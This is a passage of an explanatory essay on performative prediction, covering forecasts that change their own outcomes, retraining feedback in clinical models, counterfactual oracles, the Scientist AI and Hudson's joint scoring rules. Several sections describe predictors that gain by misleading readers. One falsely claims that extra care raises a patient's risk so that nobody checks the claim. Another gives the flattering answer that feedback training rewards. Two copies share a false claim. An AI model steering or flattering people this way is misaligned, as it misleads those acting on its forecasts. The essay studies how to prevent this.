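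Under the broader rule, developers would have to ignore live accuracy not only in training but also when they choose a prior, a method of rewriting the data, or a rule for how the scaffold picks among self-consistent forecasts. They could still compare lines of predictors on old data or hidden answers. But they can't stop customers from moving to the line with the best published record, which selects for influence in the same way.

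### Six ways to update a predictor

Retraining is only one way to keep a predictor current. The table compares six.

| Update route | What returns | Training only on frozen data | Scoring only unread answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Effects of earlier answers, as records | Protects each run, but not the series | Still works if new outcomes come only from hidden answers |
| Choosing versions by live results | A reward for influence | Fails | Still works if developers compare only hidden answers |
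| Training on user feedback | A reward for pleasing or persuading readers | Fails | Fails, since nobody can rate a hidden answer |
| Online weight changes | Effects of each answer, almost at once | Fails | Still works if only hidden answers change the weights |
| Stored memory | Effects of earlier answers, without any training | Protects the weights, but not the answers | Fails if the memory holds results of published answers |
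| Retrieval | Earlier answers, as apparent evidence | Protects the weights, but not the answers | Protects the score, but not the evidence |

Scheduled retraining also causes an error each time the developers replace a model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this error grows with the strength of the reaction and with the distance between the old and new predictions. When the agency replaces its forecast of 10 with one of 15, sales rise by half the difference, so the new forecast is 2.5 too low. Its squared error is 6.25 (0.5² × 5²).

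A counterfactual oracle could avoid most of this by taking its new data only from hidden days. But a forecast can also affect sales on later days. Suppose shoppers who stocked up yesterday buy less today, so that yesterday's forecast p lowers today's sales by 0.15p. Sales on a hidden day are then 10 − 0.15p, and the oracle settles on 8.7 instead of 10. It has learned to predict sales when people have read yesterday's forecast but not today's.

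Unlike the other routes, training on user feedback uses a signal about the reader rather than the event. Bengio and colleagues single out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human judges prefer, and argue that it explicitly rewards answers for their effect on the judges. Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether a planned branch would survive, and the honest answer is 30%. If she rates an answer of 70% more highly, training will favour the flattering answer, and she may open a branch she would otherwise have dropped.

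The ratings could safely serve as evidence instead. The Scientist AI would record a shopkeeper's two-star rating of an answer as one more fact to explain, and would not train the predictor to earn more stars. Using ratings as a reward is a problem even if the developers collected them before they closed the data set, because the ratings still measure how earlier answers affected readers.

Updating the weights online shortens the loop from months to days or seconds. If the agency's predictor moves a fifth of the way towards the latest sales figure every evening, the gap between its forecast and 20,000 masks shrinks by 10% a day and falls below 100 masks after 44 days. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such small steps converge if ε is below a stricter limit, about 0.38 here. The mask forecast converges even though its ε is above that limit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

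Updating the predictor online also breaks the proof that the Scientist AI's target doesn't favor some futures over others. For the proof to hold, swapping certain futures must leave the data unchanged. If each answer can influence the next record, the swap changes the data too. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem as long as only hidden answers change its weights.

Stored memory can bring the feedback loop back even if the predictor's weights stay frozen. Suppose the agency gives its predictor a notebook with entries like "Monday: forecast 10, sales 15". If the predictor answers each day with the previous day's sales, its forecasts over three days will be 10, 15 and 17.5. The Scientist AI avoids this because its predictor is stateless, but a stateless predictor must be given every relevant fact again with each question. The agency could compromise by recording only results from days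 when the forecast was hidden.

Retrieval can make a predictor more confident for no good reason. In the earlier example of weak banks, ten records led the predictor to favour a 20% failure rate over a 50% one, with a probability of 87%, and to forecast 24%. Suppose three newspapers now report that weak banks are fairly safe, relying entirely on that forecast. If the predictor finds the articles and treats each as independent evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the 20% rate is correct, the probability of that rate rises to 98% and the forecast falls to about 20.5%, even though no new bank has failed or survived. The Scientist AI records who made each claim, which would help if the articles named their source, but an article that just called the banks safe would still mislead it.

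### Clinical models that learn from their own effects

Clinical risk scores are a more concrete example of retraining on outcomes that a model has changed. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse what they call naive updating, where a hospital uses a risk score to decide whom to help, then replaces it with a new score fitted to the results.

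They illustrate the danger with flu vaccination. In a population without vaccines, risk assessments justify a large vaccination campaign. After the campaign, flu looks much less dangerous, and a score fitted to the new records could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine. Similarly, if a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors may take patients off it, and the next score would then underestimate the drug's danger.

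In their model, a higher score always leads doctors to do more, and doing more always lowers the risk, so there is exactly one self-consistent score. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updating either converges to this score, jumping above and below it on the way, or ends up alternating between two values. Which of these happens depends on how strongly the risk responds to the score.

Consider patients who would have a 60% risk without any score. In one hospital, each point of the score lowers their risk by half a point. In another, each point lowers it by 1.2 points, down to a minimum risk of 5%.

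| Version of the score | Score in the first hospital | Score in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 54% |

In the hospital with the weaker response, the score settles at 40%, and 40% of these patients then have the bad outcome. The score is perfectly calibrated, but the patients do worse than they did with the original score of 60%, which led doctors to do enough to bring the risk down to 30%. In the other hospital, every second version of the score puts the risk at almost zero, so doctors do little, and 54% of patients have the bad outcome.

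Perdomo and colleagues view retraining more favourably, as a natural way to bring a model into balance with the world it affects. Their view suits a forecast whose readers mainly want an accurate number, but not a score that doctors use to decide whom to treat.

Liley and colleagues also show by counterexample that better modelling can worsen measured performance once doctors act on the scores. They warn that a hospital may therefore refuse to replace an old score with a better one. Their results are theoretical. They assume that each new score uses only the latest records and that the population and the doctors' responses stay the same. They suggest three solutions: more complex models that account for the interventions, holdout sets like those in the pre-eclampsia example, and controlled interventions.

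Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated the size of the damage by simulating the use of prediction models on 130,000 admissions to intensive care in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. They held sensitivity at 90%, so the model had to flag 90% of the patients who would die, and measured specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag.

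After one retraining, the model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. This is likely because successful treatment had left many survivors who looked very ill on admission, so the new model could no longer tell them apart from patients who would die. It had to flag more people to still catch 90% of the deaths. Among 900 survivors, a fall in specificity from 80% to 60% would double the false alarms from 180 to 360.

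Other models' effects also reduced performance. A model that predicted deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use. When they ran the two models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Closing a predictor's data set would not keep out other predictors' effects.

Vaid and colleagues conclude that no updating method seems to work in every case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid describes a "model-eat-model world" and recommends that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected. The size of the losses depends on how the simulated clinicians behave, and hospitals rarely know in advance how closely their staff will follow a model. No known study has measured the same effect in a hospital that retrained its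 model on its own results.

### How far do deployed systems already learn?

In medicine, continual updating is still mostly a goal. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) notes that researchers have developed and applied updating methods mainly on research databases. It warns that updating live systems may make a model less useful by "updating away useful signals". Exceptions include the update of the Scottish admissions score SPARRA.

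Three years later, Balcarcel and colleagues still found little evidence or guidance on how to update clinical models safely. Medical technology regulators have traditionally assumed that a product stays the same after approval, and TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how a model's own effects might change its performance. Balcarcel and colleagues want regulators to require regular recalibration and monitoring after deployment. Monitoring would help reveal feedback, but recalibrating to outcomes the model had changed would strengthen that feedback.

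Sudden changes in practice are one reason to update a predictor. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) gives the example of a new safety alert about a drug. People can rewrite a rule-based system by hand the same day, but a machine-learning system needs data from after the alert, which don't exist yet. The paper also warns that systems that learn continuously could reinforce their own prognoses by influencing treatment.

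Commercial language models mostly update through a series of frozen runs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, which would make little sense if the weights were continually trained on current events. But the runs follow each other closely. Claude Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks after Fable 5, with about five more months of knowledge. People were already using earlier Claude models during those months, and we can't tell from a cutoff date how much of the new text those models wrote or influenced.

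Developers already use feedback training and retrieval. They have a strong reason to add recent information, since customers can switch to a competitor whose model is more up to date. A developer who withheld answers to collect clean data would also have to explain to customers why some questions got no reply.

How often a predictor needs new data depends on the subject, and it may need it less often than competition suggests. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023, with and without retraining. They measured accuracy partly by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home.

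| Schedule | AUROC | Share of patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.875 | 83.0% |
| Every six months | 0.893 | 85.9% |
| Every three months | 0.892 | 85.7% |

Retraining twice a year corrected about 29 more predictions per 1,000 patients, and retraining four times a year did no better. Performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. This was a simulation, so no clinician acted on the predictions. The gains therefore come from keeping up with changes in the world, and the results don't include the harm that Vaid and colleagues measured. For this task, at least, a hospital could get the benefit of fresh data from two closed runs a year and use the months between them to check how much the last version had changed the records.

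## Can a predictor learn safely from answers people did read?

Both remedies discard most of the data produced after deployment. A frozen predictor learns nothing from that data until the next training run, and a mask agency that hides one forecast in ten learns only from the mornings when the forecast is hidden. But only the other mornings show how shoppers react to a forecast, which the agency needs to know to remove own-effect error. The difficulty is learning from those mornings without rewarding the predictor for causing events that are easy to forecast.

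### Recording the forecast as a cause

A sales record might list the date, the number of infections and the masks sold. Suppose the agency adds a column for the forecast it published that morning, then trains a second model to predict sales from the other columns. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this predicting from predictions. The second model can estimate what the shops would sell if the agency published a different forecast.

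Suppose two days are alike except for the forecast. On one, the agency publishes 10 and the shops sell 15 (in thousands, as before). On the other, it publishes 20 and they sell 20. Sales rose by 5 when the forecast rose by 10, so the strength of the reaction is 0.5, and demand without a forecast is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. The agency can now work out the self-consistent forecast of 20.

In practice, an agency usually changes its forecast because something else has changed. The counterfactual oracle predicted 10 before the epidemic, when sales were 15, and 20 after it, when sales were 30. The same calculation gives a reaction of (30 − 15) / (20 − 10) = 1.5, three times the true figure. It also gives a demand of 15 − 1.5 × 10 = 0, which would mean that nobody in the city would buy a mask without a forecast.

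Adding infection numbers to the records doesn't help if they fully determine the forecast. Suppose demand without a forecast is 2x, where x is the number of infections in hundreds, and the agency always publishes 2x. Sales are then 2x + 0.5 × 2x = 3x. Three explanations fit every record, but they imply different sales if the agency were to publish the self-consistent forecast, 4x.

| Explanation | Formula for sales | Sales in the records | Sales if the agency publishes 4x |
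|---|---|---|---|
| Only infections matter | 3x | 3x | 3x |
| Both matter (the truth) | 2x + 0.5p | 3x | 4x |
| Only the forecast matters | 1.5p | 3x | 6x |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a predictor always gives the same answer for the same inputs, then without further assumptions no amount of data can separate the effect of its answers from the effect of the inputs.

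The agency can solve this problem by randomly varying the forecasts it publishes and estimating how sales react. Suppose sales vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2, and the agency adds or subtracts 1 at random from each forecast. After n days the standard error of the estimated reaction is 2/√n, so the agency needs 400 days to bring it down to 0.1. If it adds or subtracts 2 instead, it needs only 100 days, but its forecasts are less accurate. Near the self-consistent forecast, sales move by half of any change in the published figure, so the smaller variation adds 0.25 to the squared error each day and the larger one adds 1, for a total of 100 in both cases.

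The data then cover only the forecasts that the old predictor had some chance of publishing. If the published forecast varies by 1 around 10, the data show how shoppers react to 9 or 11, but not to 40. Some operators already add noise to protect people's privacy, and that noise would supply the variation. Others have good reasons not to add it. A lender, for example, would have to set interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is currently an obstacle.

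Their other two solutions need no randomness, but they rely on assumptions about demand. One works when the predictor's formula is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the agency publishes a forecast of 2x + 0.1x², and sales are 3x + 0.05x². If the agency knows that demand rises in a straight line with infections, the curve in sales must come from people's reaction to the forecast, and 0.05 / 0.1 gives the correct reaction of 0.5. But if demand also contains a 0.05x² term, sales become 3x + 0.1x², and the same calculation gives a reaction of 1, for which no self-consistent forecast exists.

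The other solution uses forecasts that move in steps. If the agency rounds to the nearest 5, a few extra infections can push the published figure from 10 to 15 while demand barely changes. Sales then jump by about 2.5, and dividing that by the 5-point change in the forecast again gives 0.5.

When these conditions held, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that ordinary supervised learning, with the prediction as an extra input, learned relationships that carried over to new predictors. Their analysis assumes that a forecast changes only the outcome it is about, so it doesn't cover shoppers who stock up after one forecast and buy less the next day. It also requires operators to save the predictions they published, because without those records they can't separate the predictions' effect from other causes.

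### Asking what an answer would cause

The Scientist AI puts the same idea into the questions its predictor must answer. Bengio and colleagues require it to handle questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)),

which is the probability of y in context x if the operators release q as the answer to the question of a given b.

The "do" separates what an answer causes from what it reveals. If a careful newspaper prints a 99% risk of failure, readers will suspect that the bank already had bad loans. But if somebody sets the printed figure to 99% regardless of the bank's condition, the figure is no evidence about its past loans. Under "do", the predictor must therefore keep its estimate of last month's loans and change only its estimates of what happens next.

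Each such question has a single answer even when several forecasts are self-consistent, so training has a definite target and doesn't require a choice among those forecasts. For the newspaper's bank, the predictor should answer 20% under do(20%), and 99% under both do(60%) and do(99%).

Bengio and colleagues also require that no training signal flow back through the released answer into the predictor. Suppose training simulates a bank run started by a published prediction of 99%. Training may correct the predictor's estimate of how many depositors would run, but it may not adjust the predictor to release a different figure or to release the same one more readily. This blocks the second term in the slope of the expected loss, the term Hudson had to put back by hand to produce steering.

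The scaffold, the separate program that decides what to release, then looks for a self-consistent value. If there is none, it may release one that comes close. In the city that rations masks when the forecast exceeds 12, a forecast of 12 leads to sales of 15 and is off by 3. Any higher forecast leads to sales of 8 and is off by more than 4, so the scaffold would publish 12.

The same rule fails badly in Hudson's intensive care unit, where a forecast above 70% brings extra care that cuts the risk of dying from 90% to 20%. A forecast of 70% misses by 20 points, and one just above 70% misses by about 50. The forecast with the smallest error is therefore 70%, so the patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die.

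The scaffold's check for harm might not catch this, because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it. If patients without a score also get no extra care, 90% die either way, and the check finds no added risk. The scaffold would need a rule that puts saving patients ahead of a close match. Bengio and colleagues list both closeness and predicted harm among the acceptable criteria, but don't say which should come first.

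### Choosing among self-consistent answers

When several answers qualify, the scaffold chooses by audited criteria such as lower predicted harm, which picks 20% over 99% for the newspaper's bank.

Zezulka and Genin give a reason to be uneasy about forecasts chosen for their consequences. In their employment office, policymakers disagree about whether the best training courses should go to workers at moderate risk or at the highest risk. If the office adjusts its predictions to suit one side's goals, the two sides can no longer use them to settle the dispute. A published 20% for the bank has a milder form of this problem, since depositors would read it as a plain estimate when a safety rule had chosen it over 99%. The newspaper could avoid misleading them by publishing the rule too, but some readers might then take any reassuring figure as a sign of danger.

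Heitzig would remove the choice. His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Write f(C) for the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C, and f(∅) for its probability if the oracle reports nothing. The set must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Readers may focus on any part C′ of the reported set, and every outcome they then cause must be in the set. Each outcome in the set must also be one that readers would cause by focusing on some part of it.

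If f(C) only had to lie somewhere in C, the oracle would again have to choose between answers. Heitzig imagines a startup whose investors and staff react to the forecast, so that a 10% chance of success would be accurate if announced, and so would a 90% chance. Each figure alone satisfies this looser condition. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 does too, but it gives no information.

Under the stricter condition, a smallest set always exists, by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski about ordered collections, and the oracle must report it. In simple cases, the oracle can build this set in steps. It starts with the outcome expected if it says nothing, adds whatever would happen if readers heard any part of the set so far, and repeats until nothing new appears.

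In the newspaper example, the bank has a 20% chance of failing whether the paper publishes nothing or publishes 20%, so the set contains only 20%. The rule reaches this result without anyone having to judge that a bank run is bad. But suppose a blank space in the newspaper alarms depositors and raises the risk to 60%. Publishing 60% would then start a run and raise the risk to 99%, so the set would contain 60% and 99%. A forecast of 20% would still be self-consistent and far safer. An audited preference for less harm would select it, but the fixed rule never adds it to the set.

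The startup example shows a related weakness. Heitzig adds a third self-consistent forecast, 80%, and gives the startup a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no forecast. Starting from 40%, reactions lower the chance towards 10%, so the smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. He also describes an even-handed version that must contain every self-consistent single-figure forecast and runs from 10% to 90%. A founder who hears that range succeeds about 41% of the time, roughly as often as one who hears no forecast.

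Heitzig leaves open which version is better. People still have to choose between them, but they can do so once, before anyone asks a question, which gives a predictor less room to influence the result than choosing again for each question. The drawback is that the rule ignores harm. He presents it as a candidate for the audited criteria in the Scientist AI, and the two could work together if the scaffold blocked any set that included a dangerous outcome.

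Neither method protects against false estimates of how people would react. If the predictor wrongly estimated that publishing 20% would raise the bank's risk to 60%, then 20% would fail the audited criteria as inconsistent, and the set would grow to include 60% and 99%. Heitzig would train the network that makes these estimates for accuracy alone, with no gradient through the search's choice of answer. But he lists estimating reactions to reports that nobody has made as an open problem, because only the released report gets an outcome.

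### Forecasts for each possible action

Another approach is for the predictor to forecast what would follow from each action a reader might take. A doctor could learn that a patient has a 90% risk of dying without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Both figures stay true whatever the doctor decides after reading them. Zezulka and Genin recommend such forecasts for public services because people with different aims can all use them.

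Training such a predictor on outcomes gives it a new incentive to mislead. Only the action someone takes produces an outcome to score, so the predictor gets a lower loss if the reader chooses an action whose result is easy to forecast. In the intensive care unit, an honest forecast has an expected log loss of 0.33 nats for patients who go without the extra care and 0.50 for patients who get it. As Hudson points out, the predictor can claim that the care would raise the risk above 90%. The doctor then withholds it, so nobody checks the false claim against an outcome.

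Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent it from gaining by misleading the reader if the reader always takes the action with the best forecast and the rule treats all outcomes alike. In their example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 25% of the time. If the predictor is honest, the reader takes the first action and the predictor's expected log score is −0.69 (higher is better). If it claims that the first succeeds only 20% of the time, the reader takes the second, and its expected score rises to −0.56. A rule that favoured good outcomes could avoid the problem, but its designers would have to specify which outcomes are good.

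Hudson's remedy is a joint scoring rule. Two or more predictors forecast every action, and each receives its own score minus the average of the others'. Suppose both predictors understate the first action and the reader takes the second. Each scores −0.56 on the second action, so each receives −0.56 − (−0.56) = 0. Neither gains from the easier forecast, because it raises both scores equally.

Suppose only one of them lies, and the reader relies on the more favourable forecast for each action. The reader takes the first action. The honest predictor scores −0.69 and the liar −0.92, so the honest one receives 0.22 and the liar loses 0.22.

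Hudson proves that, under this arrangement, whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts alone, the reader takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, but the reader can give predictors a reason to be honest about those too by sometimes picking at random among the acceptable actions. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one work. The reader can handle a long list of actions by comparing one half with the other and repeating with the chosen half, so 1,024 possible actions take ten comparisons.

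In the experiments, Hudson created competition either by training a network against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions, or by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same network. With either method, the simulated user's benefit and the accuracy over all eight actions kept rising, while both were lower without competition.

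For networks that already steered, training against an identical copy worked only about as well as removing the gradient through the user's choice, because the two methods give nearly the same corrections. The dropout version was faster and left the user better off. Hudson suggests that small disagreements create an incentive to have the more accurate prediction's action chosen, but the experiment didn't test this. Changing the scoring rule, using more than two predictors or training first on historical data made no major difference.

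The experiments used an artificial world of eight actions and eight outcomes, and the proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Two copies of one model could also make the same false claim and both score zero. Either copy could score higher by giving a different answer, but this discourages the false claim only if each copy aims only to maximize its own score. The method also needs a decision-maker with a list of actions to choose from, so it suits a doctor better than a crowd of depositors who each decide alone after reading the same headline.

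### Combining the parts

These methods could reduce the drawbacks of both remedies if each kind of data were used for a separate purpose. The mask agency would start with a predictor trained on frozen records. It would hide one forecast in ten at random and use those days to correct for drift. On the remaining days, it would record the published forecast alongside sales and use those records only to estimate how shoppers react. It would then use a rule fixed in advance to turn the two estimates into a published figure. No known study has tested this combination, although some of its parts have support.

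| Part | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Scoring only hidden answers | Small simulations by Armstrong and O'Rorke, with no change in the outside world |
| Estimating the reaction from recorded forecasts | Proofs and experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, under their stated conditions |
| "Do" questions with no signal flowing back | A design by Bengio and colleagues, without experiments |
| Reporting a set by a fixed rule | Proofs and a worked example by Heitzig |
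| Scoring predictors against each other | Proofs and toy experiments by Hudson |

We can use the mask example to estimate how much the agency might gain. Suppose the epidemic has doubled demand to 20, and the agency publishes a forecast of 20 on 90 days out of 100. Sales average 30 on those days and 20 on the ten hidden days. Publishing a forecast of 20 therefore raises sales by 10, so the strength of the reaction is 0.5. If sales vary as much as before, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03. The agency can then publish the self-consistent forecast of 40. If the estimated reaction were off by two standard errors, that forecast would miss actual sales by about 3, compared with 10 for the counterfactual oracle alone.

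This estimate depends on hiding forecasts at random, which makes the days without a forecast comparable with the others. It also assumes that shoppers react to a missing forecast as they would to a forecast of zero, which is true in the mask city because the example is set up that way. If a blank space alarmed them, the agency would do better to compare days with different published figures. No one in the city has ever seen a forecast of 40, so the agency would be wise to raise the figure in steps and check the reaction at each one.

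Training on days when people read the forecast must not reward the predictor for influencing the outcome. Estimating how people reacted on a given day treats the published forecast as a fixed fact, so the predictor gets no credit for causing the outcome. But if developers compare versions on the days that followed each version's own forecasts, a version that causes bank runs looks more accurate than one that doesn't. To avoid this, developers would have to compare versions on identical records or on answers nobody read.

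The combination is weakest where a wrong forecast does the most damage. Suppose the newspaper varies its published estimates for weak banks at random between 15% and 25%. The banks fail 20% of the time whichever figure it prints, so the predictor learns to predict no reaction from depositors. Now suppose another bank has a 55% risk of failing if nobody reads a forecast. The predictor predicts that publishing 55% would change nothing, the newspaper prints the figure, and depositors run. The only direct way to discover the threshold beforehand would be to print a figure above 50% for a bank that might otherwise have survived. Records of earlier panics might give some warning. Without them, the newspaper would have to withhold any forecast outside the tested range.
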